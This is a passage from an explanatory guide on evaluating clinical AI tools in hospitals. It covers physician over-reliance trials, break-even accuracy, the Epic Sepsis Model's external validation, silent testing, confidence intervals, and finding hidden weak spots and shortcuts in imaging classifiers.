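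Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. The overall score covered the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Difference after adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall diagnostic accuracy | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
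| Accuracy of the top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The two results are not independent, because the registered scoring gave up to 18 points for the top-choice diagnosis and only one point for each of the other plausible diagnoses.

These averages include the three vignettes on which both groups received sound advice. If the whole difference came from the other three, top-choice accuracy on those fell by about 29 points, twice the unadjusted gap of 14.4. The effect on physicians who read the wrong advice was probably larger, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

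But the 29-point drop is not an over-reliance rate, because the trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without advice. If a physician would have missed a diagnosis alone but found it with ChatGPT's help, wrong advice lowers the score even though the physician has not abandoned a correct judgement. To separate this lost help from harm, Qazi and colleagues would have needed each physician's answer before seeing the advice, or a third group working without ChatGPT. The result also shows only that the 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice, since finding out whether the training helped would have required an untrained group.

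Half of the advice in the error group was wrong, which is far more than users of a good program would see. If only one recommendation in ten were wrong, a 29-point drop on those cases would lower average accuracy by about 3 points. But physicians would probably check the advice less if errors were that rare, so the drop on those cases might be larger than it was in the trial.

Testers can make the conditions more realistic. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the supposed AI some credibility before the wrong ones appeared. Xu and colleagues used their skin classifier's own mistakes and showed them about as often as the classifier made them. Real mistakes are better where a hospital can collect enough of them, because invented ones may be easier or harder to notice.

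Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. Someone has already selected the relevant findings, and the doctor cannot go back and examine the patient again. The sample was small too, with 22 physicians in each group and only three vignettes with planted errors. Three different errors might have produced quite a different result. (In a later trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warning signals as a remedy.)

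### When a program that misleads people is still worth using

Even a precise over-reliance rate is not enough to decide whether to use a program. CORA misled physicians in over a third of the 48 cases where it could have, but it also had 171 opportunities to correct them, and they were much more accurate with it.

The decision depends on how much users gain when the program is right, how much they lose when it is wrong, and how often each happens. For the lay people who saw LLM explanations in Xu's experiment, the gain was 13.4 percentage points and the loss 21.1. If the classifier is right in a share *a* of cases, the net gain in points is

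13.4 × *a* − 21.1 × (1 − *a*).

At the classifier's accuracy of 83.3%, this gives 11.2 − 3.5, or the 7.7 points that Xu and colleagues observed. The gain disappears when *a* equals 21.1 / (13.4 + 21.1), or about 61%. Below this break-even accuracy, people would do better without the program, even if it were right more than half the time. The calculation assumes that users would follow the program just as often if its accuracy fell, which is reasonable if nobody tells them about the fall.

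An average accuracy above the 61% break-even is not enough if the program has a weak spot where it falls below that level. Suppose the classifier is right about 88% of ordinary moles and 41% of an unusual kind that makes up a tenth of all cases. Its average is still 83.3%, and people gain about 7.6 points on average from using it. But they gain 9.3 points on the ordinary moles and lose 7 on the unusual ones, so they would do better to use the program only for ordinary moles.

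The break-even also varies by type of case, because a program can help only users who would otherwise be wrong and mislead only those who would otherwise be right. The next table applies the rates for Chanda's physicians (64% helped, 35% misled) to cases of different difficulty.

| Users' accuracy alone | Gain when the program is right (points) | Loss when it is wrong (points) | Break-even accuracy |
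|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32.0 | 17.5 | 35% |
| 70% | 19.2 | 24.5 | 56% |
| 90% | 6.4 | 31.5 | 83% |

At the same over-reliance rate, a program that is right 60% of the time would help considerably on cases people find hard and do serious harm on cases they find easy. The difference may be smaller in practice, since people probably resist wrong advice more firmly on easy cases. Cases that are easy for people can still be hard for a program. Zewe reports that the AI systems in Xu's study did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, but people did much better when an image showed atypical symptoms or unrelated features. The systems were less accurate on those images, even though they would have needed to be more accurate there to be worth using.

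Different users also need separate calculations. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classifying images of skin lesions gained 3 points from correct advice and lost 7 from incorrect advice. They would therefore break even when about 70% of the advice was correct, though this is approximate because the figures are small and rounded.

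These calculations treat all mistakes as equally serious. But missing a melanoma is usually worse than sending someone with a harmless mole to a specialist, and most of the improvement in Xu's experiment came from recognizing harmless moles. If losing a correct answer to wrong advice mattered three times as much as gaining one from right advice, the break-even accuracy would rise from 61% to 82.5%, just below the classifier's actual accuracy. A hospital should therefore count missed diseases and false alarms separately and decide how to weigh them before it sees the results.

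### Testing users and program together

In the experiments by Chanda, Qazi and Xu, users saw advice that the program had already prepared. Someone consulting a chatbot also has to decide what to tell it and which of its suggestions to believe. Either step can go wrong even if the chatbot can give the correct answer.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,298 UK adults each imagined being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one scenario, a student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could talk to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) for as long as they liked. A control group used whatever they would normally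 use at home, such as a search engine.

When given the full scenario directly, the LLMs named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same LLMs named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

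The LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Users then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. On average, an LLM suggested about two conditions, of which 34% were relevant, and the users' final lists were only slightly better, at 39%. Much of the problem was therefore that users failed to obtain or recognize good advice, which a test for over-reliance alone would have missed.

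Some of the advice was also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also tried to predict these results without human participants. The LLMs' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did with them. In several cases, an LLM scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. LLMs that played the patient were also poor substitutes for real users. They named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, but the scenarios they found easy differed from those that people found easy. This is a reason for caution about the results of the AI agent MIRA, which also questioned a simulated patient.

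The participants used LLMs from 2024. Current ones are much more capable and may be better at asking for missing information, but Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether higher scores on medical tests would lead to better results with real users. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar problem in an earlier trial with physicians, where access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone.

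Lay people can benefit from a diagnostic program under other conditions. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) describes a randomized experiment in which participants tried to identify skin conditions from photographs. They were right 22.8% of the time with an AI tool and 7.9% with an ordinary web search. The tool may have succeeded where the chatbots failed because users with a photograph don't need to know which symptoms to mention. But even participants who saw suggestions from a panel of dermatologists were right only 36.2% of the time, so better suggestions alone would not have solved the problem.

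Before offering a chatbot to patients, a health service should let a sample of them question it in their own words about cases with known answers. The service should score what these patients decide to do and compare their results with those of people using whatever they rely on now.

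## Checking the developer's claims and testing on local patients

A program helps its users only if it is right often enough about the patients they see, but a developer's accuracy figures come from other patients. Before anyone acts on the program's output, a hospital can find out exactly what the developer tested and then test the program on its own patients.

### What the developer's evidence covers

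An accuracy figure applies to one version of a program, at one setting, on one group of patients. The first check is to write these conditions down next to the hospital's own. For the hypothetical program that looks for collapsed lungs, the comparison might be:

| | Developer's test | Hospital's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Moving suspicious X-rays to the front of a radiologist's queue | Helping night staff decide whom to send home |
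| Patients | Adults in emergency departments | Also intensive care patients |
| Equipment | Fixed machines, patient standing | Portable machines, patient lying down |
| Reference standard | Two radiologists' reading of the same X-ray | CT scan where there is one |
| Disease frequency | 50% | 2% |
| Alarm threshold | Score above 0.3 | Score above 0.5 |
| Version | 2.1 | 3.0 |

The intended use is the developer's statement of what the output is for, who should use it and for which patients. In the developer's test, a radiologist read every X-ray, so one that the program failed to flag would only have waited longer in the queue. If night staff send patients home based on the program's output alone, the same error could leave a collapsed lung untreated.

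Equipment can matter as much as the patients. When a patient lies down, the escaped air tends to gather at the front of the chest instead of the top, so it looks different on an X-ray. A program that learned from X-rays of standing patients may not recognize it.

The reference standard is the method testers use to decide what each patient really had. If they rely on two radiologists reading the same X-rays as the program, they will count a collapsed lung that both radiologists overlook as healthy, and score the program as correct if it misses the collapse too. CT scans show smaller collapses than X-rays do, so the program's sensitivity would probably be lower if testers used CT as the standard.

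Test sets often have a much higher proportion of sick patients than a hospital sees, because collecting enough of them would otherwise take a long time. With the same sensitivity and specificity as in the earlier example, about 95% of the program's flags would be correct in the developer's test, compared with 27% at the hospital.

The threshold is the score above which the program raises an alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses, so a sensitivity measured at a threshold of 0.3 does not hold at 0.5. An update can change all of these results, so a test of version 2.1 is weak evidence about version 3.0.

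If the two columns differ, or the developer cannot fill in its column, the hospital has no direct evidence for what it plans to do. The hospital can narrow its plan to match what the developer tested, or run its own test of the difference.

### What developers have to disclose

A hospital's location and the program's legal category determine which items in the developer's column the hospital has a legal right to demand.

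In the European Union, Article 13 of the AI Act will require the provider of a "high-risk" system to give instructions for use to the organization that deploys it. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in testing, any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and the arrangements for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people, specifications for the input data, and relevant information about the training and test data. Article 13 doesn't mention disease frequency or the reference standard by name, so a hospital should ask for both.

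These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as police face recognition. The date is August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety certification, including many medical devices. Until then, European hospitals can rely on the existing medical device rules, which require instructions that state a device's purpose, target patients and performance.

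In the United States, the first thing to establish is whether a program is legally a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document issued in January, explains which programs are not. A program escapes device regulation if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and single test results.
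- It makes recommendations to health professionals, without replacing their judgement.
- It lets them review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the program.

The collapsed-lung program is therefore a device, and so is any program that advises patients directly. Programs for urgent decisions are devices too, because the user is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning and because, as the FDA notes, automation bias gets worse when people have to act quickly. By this reasoning, a sepsis alarm would be a device. But the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on a program that proposes diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values for a professional to review, even if it sometimes proposes only one. An LLM used in this way could reach doctors without FDA review.

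For programs outside device regulation, the FDA recommends that developers disclose much of the information needed for the first check. The software or its labelling should identify the intended users and patients, and describe the development data well enough for a professional to judge whether the patients in it resemble local ones. It should also report the validation results, including any groups in which performance was untested or highly variable. For each patient, the output should flag missing or unexpected input values. These recommendations are not binding, and developers may use another approach if it allows the same independent review.

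The guidance does not specify what the labelling of regulated devices should contain. The FDA has not yet finalized its guidance on AI-enabled devices but planned to do so over the coming year, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Authorization also does not guarantee strong clinical evidence. Stanford HAI reports that most of the 258 AI devices authorized in 2025 came through pathways that do not require new clinical trials. Among devices that had clinical studies, only 2.4% had data from a randomized trial.

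A second set of US rules covers electronic health records, and these rules will soon become weaker. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record systems, and hospitals need a certified system to avoid lower Medicare payments. A 2023 rule required developers of certified systems to supply what is often called a "model card" for the predictive programs they provide. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the card had to state the intended use, out-of-scope uses, and the training and test data. It had to be in plain language, and users had to be able to open it from within the record system.

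ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule published on October 28, ends this duty. ONC cited developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), the change takes effect on December 28, 2026, and the rule also removes a requirement for developers to manage the risks of their predictive programs.

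That is believable, since a doctor mid-shift has little reason to open a description of training data. But the people who choose a program for a hospital do have a reason, and they need to read it only once per version. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement. Hospitals and clinicians also objected that without standard disclosures, they would have to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

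Developers may still disclose any of this information under the new rule. A second law-firm summary, Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), predicts that many of the removed requirements will be left to contracts, and advises providers to review theirs. A hospital could require the information in each row of the table above as a condition of purchase, and ask for a new copy with every update. It should also keep the model cards it already has.

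### The Epic Sepsis Model

Even full disclosure would not show whether the program works as well somewhere else. External validation means testing a program on patients from places that did not supply its training data. The best-known example in hospital care involves a program that predicts sepsis. *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021) cites figures indicating that sepsis kills roughly one in seven or eight of the patients admitted with it.

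Epic Systems included a sepsis model with its electronic health record software, and by 2021 hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes it as a penalized logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a risk of sepsis. The penalty keeps the weights small so that the formula does not fit chance patterns in the training data. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

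Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A program that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always ranks sick patients above healthy ones has an AUC of 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. They looked at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and found that sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The AUC was 0.63. The hospital's alarm threshold was within the range that Epic suggested, and produced these results:

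| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was only 33%, so it missed two of every three patients with sepsis. It still raised an alarm in 18% of all stays, or about 22 newly flagged patients a day. Fewer than three of them developed sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%.

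Even these figures overstate the model's usefulness, because doctors had already recognized sepsis in many of the patients it correctly flagged. Wong and colleagues found that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each one. Such a count is more useful to a hospital than the AUC because it measures what the program could add to existing care.

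At the hospital's threshold, the model classified about 80% of stays correctly, while a program that never raised an alarm would have classified 93% correctly. MedCity News (2021) misread the AUC when it reported that the model classified only 63% of patients correctly.

#### Why the developer's figures were higher

Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the two analyses defined sepsis and its onset differently. He did not accuse Epic of a mistake. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign to charge for treatment. Singh considered these codes imprecise and not what matters to a health system or its patients. The Michigan team instead used clinical criteria, which also helped them determine when sepsis began.

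The timing of a sepsis score matters because the score tends to rise as doctors respond to a patient's illness. Once a doctor suspects sepsis and orders tests or antibiotics, the record contains strong clues to the diagnosis. An evaluation that counts scores from after that point credits the program with finding what the doctor already suspected.

A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* by Kamran and colleagues (2024), showed how large this effect can be. Epic's model ranked patients correctly about 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but 62% of the time when they counted only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also left out scores from after doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood, the model did about as well as guessing. The program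 and the hospital were the same throughout, so the results differed because of which scores the researchers counted.

Michigan's patients may also have differed from those Epic used. But Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* notes that some of the higher figures came from Epic's work with researchers at other health systems. A change of hospital alone therefore seems less likely to explain the drop than the change in definition and timing, although the 2021 study changed all of these at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

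Epic objected that the study had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model, and that a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms. The second point is true, but a higher threshold would also have missed more than two-thirds of sepsis cases, and it could not have improved the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. The objection about tuning is stronger if tuning includes refitting the formula to local patients, but it also implies that hospitals could not expect the published accuracy from the model as delivered.

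In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic was overhauling the model. Epic changed the inputs and the definition of sepsis onset, and began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it. The 2021 results are therefore weak evidence of how accurate the revised version is. A single new accuracy figure can't replace them, because two hospitals that train the model on their own patients end up with different formulas, and each formula needs its own test.

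### Running a silent test

In a silent test, also called shadow deployment, the program runs on the hospital's current patients, and the hospital records its outputs without showing them to the staff treating those patients. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that an FDA discussion paper from August 2026 listed silent testing among the ways developers of generative AI devices might confirm that their products work in practice. The FDA's paper does not commit the agency to anything, but a hospital can run such a test without waiting for a regulator.

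The test has to be silent because visible outputs change the results. If an alarm leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alarm will look false even though it was correct. A wrong flag will look right if the radiologist accepts it in her report.

Testing the program on past records is quicker than testing it in live use and is a sensible first step, but it can miss practical problems. By the time a record is archived, someone may have filled in missing values and corrected errors. In live use, a laboratory result may arrive three hours late, or a portable X-ray machine may send images in a format that the program handles badly.

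Before the test starts, the hospital should settle on the program version, the alarm threshold, the reference standard and the lowest results it would accept. Otherwise it will be tempted to pick whichever threshold makes the program look best on these patients. If the hospital wants to use the results to choose a threshold, it should confirm the choice on a new group of patients.

The test should include every eligible patient over a set period, since a selection of interesting cases would not reflect normal work. The hospital should record the time of each output and each time the program produced none. It can then count only the outputs that came early enough to be useful, and see how often the program was earlier than the staff.

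The people who decide what each patient really had should not know the program's output. They should also look for disease among the patients the program cleared, which is the hardest part of the test. Suppose the collapsed-lung program flags 670 of 10,000 X-rays, and experts confirm 180 of the flags. The experts then recheck a random 500 of the 9,330 cleared X-rays and find no collapses. Up to 0.6% of the cleared X-rays could still plausibly show one (the next part explains why). At that rate, the program would have missed 56 patients, and its sensitivity would be 76% instead of 100%.

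A hospital that cannot recheck every X-ray the program cleared can focus on the most likely misses. It can recheck X-rays that scored just below the threshold and search cleared patients' records for a later CT scan or return visit. This will find more misses than rechecking a random sample of the same size, but the record search cannot find patients who went to another hospital.

If reviewers discover that a current patient has an untreated collapse, they should tell the treating doctor immediately and keep the program's original output in the results.

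### How many cases are enough

Any test uses a limited number of patients, so its result will differ somewhat from the program's true accuracy. A 95% confidence interval shows by how much. If a hospital could repeat the test many times with new patients, about 95% of the intervals calculated in this way would contain the true value. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases, the interval extends in each direction by approximately

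1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

If the program finds 180 of 200 collapsed lungs, *p* is 0.9 and *n* is 200, which gives 0.042. The measured sensitivity is therefore 90%, give or take about 4 percentage points. If the developer had claimed 95%, the hospital would have good evidence that the program does worse on local patients. If the program found 45 of 50, the sensitivity would also be 90%, but the interval would run from about 82% to 98%, so the developer's claim could still be true. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many cases.

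Only patients with the disease count toward measuring sensitivity. If 2% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, a hospital needs about 10,000 X-rays to collect 200 cases. Sepsis is more common, so at Michigan's rate about 3,000 hospital stays would be enough. Michigan would reach that number in less than four weeks, but a small hospital might need a year or more. It could share the work with similar hospitals that use the same version and threshold. A hospital can also measure sensitivity sooner by adding known cases from its archive, but this leaves out cases that nobody diagnosed. It also makes the disease look more common than it is, so the hospital cannot calculate predictive values directly from the enlarged set.

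The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Ten X-rays of the same patient provide less evidence than X-rays of ten different patients, because a program that misses the first may well miss the others for the same reason.

The formula also breaks down when the program makes no mistakes. With *p* equal to 1, it gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the program is certain never to fail. By the rule of three, the true failure rate after *n* cases without a failure could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*.

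The rule follows from a short calculation. If a program fails in a share *f* of cases, the chance that it gets through *n* independent cases without failing is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The highest plausible *f* is the one that makes this chance 5%, since with any higher rate such a clean run would be even less likely. Solving (1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *f* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For small *n*, it is better to solve the equation exactly, as in the first row here:

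| Cases without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A program that fails on one patient in ten would still get 30 patients right in a row about 4% of the time. In a hospital where many doctors use the program, some of them would probably see such a run, and they could easily come to trust the program completely.

### What a good local average leaves unknown

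A silent test can show that a program works well on a hospital's patients overall, but the average won't show how well it works on each kind of patient, even if the hospital tests more patients. With 2,000 collapsed lungs instead of 200, the hospital would know the program's overall sensitivity to within about 1.3 points, but it still wouldn't know whether the program had a weak spot.

The hospital can break the results down by kind of case, but some groups will contain few patients. If only five of the 200 patients had a collapsed lung after a lung biopsy and the program found all five, it might still miss 45% of such cases. Kinds of case that did not occur during the test remain untested. A test that runs from May to August will include few patients with influenza, whose X-rays may look quite different.

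A silent test also doesn't measure how staff will respond to the program, because they never see its output. The hospital has to test separately how much staff rely on the program, using the kinds of cases it gets wrong.

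## Finding weak spots that the average hides

In the running example, the program that looks for collapsed lungs finds 180 of 200 cases. Suppose the hospital reviews the 200 X-rays and notices that 140 show a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air. Doctors had already diagnosed and treated these patients. The other 60 had no drain.

| | Collapsed lungs | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
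| With a drain | 140 | 136 | 4 | 97% |
| Without a drain | 60 | 44 | 16 | 73% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 20 | 90% |

The average is closer to the figure for treated patients because they outnumber untreated patients. The program misses more than one in four untreated patients, who most need someone to notice the collapse. In an emergency department, where few patients have a drain yet, the program's overall sensitivity would be much nearer to 73%.

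Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found that an image classifier's overall score hid a weak spot. A radiologist reviewed the X-rays that the classifier had got wrong and noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no chest drain. The team checked the whole test set and found a drain in 80% of the collapsed lungs. The classifier's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall AUC of 0.87 closely matched an earlier published result and did not reveal the gap.

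Some weak spots have simpler causes. Another classifier in the study detected 98% of hip fractures overall but only 90% of the subtle ones, which made up 38 of the 643 fractures. A program also has less to learn from when a type of case is rare or its training labels are unreliable.

### Shortcuts

A chest drain can act as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without being part of the disease. Developers adjust a classifier until its answers match the labels, whether those answers are based on medical signs or other clues. A drain is usually easy to see on an X-ray, while the edge of a collapsed lung can be very faint.

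DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, looked for shortcuts in classifiers meant to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They trained their classifiers the way other teams had, with apparently excellent results. The X-rays of infected patients came from websites and figures in scientific articles, and those of uninfected patients came from a single US hospital. Any difference between the sources, such as an arrow added to an image for publication, therefore indicated whether the patient was infected. The classifiers did very well on new X-rays from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

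DeGrave and colleagues edited the images to find out what the classifiers relied on. An X-ray usually carries a small marker that shows the patient's left or right side, and the markers' style differed between the sources. When the researchers put a marker from an infected patient's X-ray onto an uninfected patient's, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose. Swapping random patches of the same size had less effect.

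External validation revealed this problem, but it cannot reveal every shortcut. The classifiers also relied on how patients were positioned, and positioning differed between infected and uninfected patients in the Spanish data too. A program that uses such a shortcut can look accurate at a second hospital and still fail on an infected patient in an unusual position.

Sometimes the data alone can expose a shortcut. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* describes a collection of eye photographs in which the images of diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, were 1,024 pixels wide and the others 512. A rule based only on image width classified 11,221 of 11,223 images correctly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. Sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in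 the one that computer scientists had assembled, but not in the three that medical professionals had curated. A hospital should therefore ask the developer whether the images of sick and healthy patients came from the same places and were processed the same way.

### Why the best average may not be the best choice

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a hospital could avoid programs that rely on shortcuts by buying the one with the highest accuracy. They trained 1,800 classifiers to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, using images from four collections, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth.

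The classifiers that had done best on the original four collections also tended to do best on the fifth as a whole, with a correlation of 0.86. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and −1 that one falls as the other rises.) The researchers then used an algorithm to search for images on which the classifiers with the best original results tended to do worst. It found 55,000, or 77% of the fifth collection, with a correlation of −0.60.

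The algorithm picked images to make the correlation as low as possible, so some reversal is unsurprising. But Salaudeen and colleagues confirmed the reversal with a different set of classifiers from the one used to select the images. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal, since the correlation was close to zero on the images that classifiers got wrong most often. The classifiers with better overall results did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest area or conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

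*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be "the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A correlation doesn't show how much worse, however. The better classifiers were still more accurate overall, so their gain in accuracy per image on the other 23% must have been more than three times their loss per image on the 77%. The loss for each patient in the larger group may have been small.

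Even so, a hospital choosing between programs should compare them on the patients it is most worried about. In the running example, a rival program might find 123 of the 140 collapsed lungs with a drain and 52 of the 60 without one. Its overall sensitivity would be 87.5%, lower than the first program's 90%, but it would find eight more of the untreated patients.

### Splitting the results by recorded features

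The simplest way to search for weak spots is to list the kinds of patient a hospital sees and calculate the program's accuracy for each. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises building test sets with these groups marked in advance. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, for example, the share of retinopathy cases that classifiers missed differed by 43 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80, but by only 3 points between men and women.

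Age and sex are easy to list because hospitals record them, but other features may matter more. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), hidden failures in medical imaging often involve technical or anatomical features, which don't always match the records developers have. For the collapsed-lung program, the list should include the size and position of the collapse, the type of X-ray machine, whether the patient was lying down, and any tubes or implants. A radiologist may have to label some of these by hand.

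For an LLM, the list should also include how much is known about the patient. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that 21 LLMs were much better at naming a diagnosis from comprehensive information than at listing the possibilities when information was lacking. An average over complete cases would hide this weakness from a hospital that planned to use an LLM at the start of an assessment. Doctors would not necessarily do better at that stage, since o1 beat two physicians at triage in the study by Brodeur and colleagues.

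A list works well for weak spots that someone already suspects. Nobody had listed chest drains before the radiologist looked at the classifier's mistakes, and splitting the results by age or sex could easily have missed the problem. Reading through the mistakes, as he did, is a good second step, but a reviewer may miss a pattern that involves only a few patients or one that the human eye doesn't detect.

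### Letting an algorithm form the groups

Slice discovery is an automatic search for groups of similar cases on which a program does unusually badly. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, applied a simplified version of an algorithm called Domino to a classifier that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. It works like this:

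1. A separate image model, trained on ordinary pictures and their captions, turns each X-ray into a list of numbers. X-rays that look alike get similar numbers. A standard statistical method then shortens the lists.
2. The classifier under test gives each X-ray a score for how likely an enlarged heart is.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts the X-rays into groups whose members have both a similar appearance and a similar score. A setting controls how much the score counts.
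4. The researchers assign a fresh set of X-rays to these groups and compare the classifier's accuracy in each group with its accuracy on all other X-rays.
5. They check which recorded features are unusually common in each group, and look at some of the images.

Bissoto and colleagues formed the groups on 22,263 X-rays and tested them on another 22,281. The classifier's sensitivity was 47% overall. Across the groups that they defined from medical records, it ranged from 39% to 60%. Across the 15 groups that the algorithm found, it ranged from 10% to 98%. Four of these groups show how varied the results were:

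| What the X-rays had in common | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| High scores from the classifier | 98% | 2% |
| Pacemakers and high scores, among other features | 77% | 76% |
| Men with a high body mass index | 10% | 95% |
| Nothing that the researchers could identify | 22% | 96% |

In the group with high scores, the classifier flagged about 98% of patients whether or not they had an enlarged heart, so a flag was useless for telling them apart. But among the heavier men, it missed about nine in ten enlarged hearts.

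The algorithm probably discovered less than the range from 10% to 98% suggests, because it used the classifier's scores to form the groups. A group of X-rays with high scores will necessarily have high sensitivity and low specificity. Groups with a recognizable feature, such as a pacemaker, are more useful because a hospital can look for that feature in new patients.

It is hard to know whether such an algorithm has found every weak spot in real data. Bissoto and colleagues therefore also added two artificial marks to a set of X-rays, in a way that created shortcuts, and confirmed that the algorithm separated every combination of the marks. But they designed these marks to have a strong effect. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had mixed results with a simpler clustering method. Among X-rays of collapsed lungs, it produced one group with many errors, where 17% of cases had a drain, and another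 with few errors, where 84% had one. On X-rays of bones and joints, it failed to separate the types of abnormality on which the researchers already knew the classifier's performance differed.

The groups also depend on the image model used in the first step. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced it with one trained on medical images, the algorithm found a group of older patients for whom sensitivity was 17%, but no longer found the heavier men. It would help a hospital to run the search with more than one image model. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that developers train image models to ignore irrelevant variation. If a model ignores a slight blur, clustering its output won't reveal that the blur causes errors.

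### Changing one thing in the input

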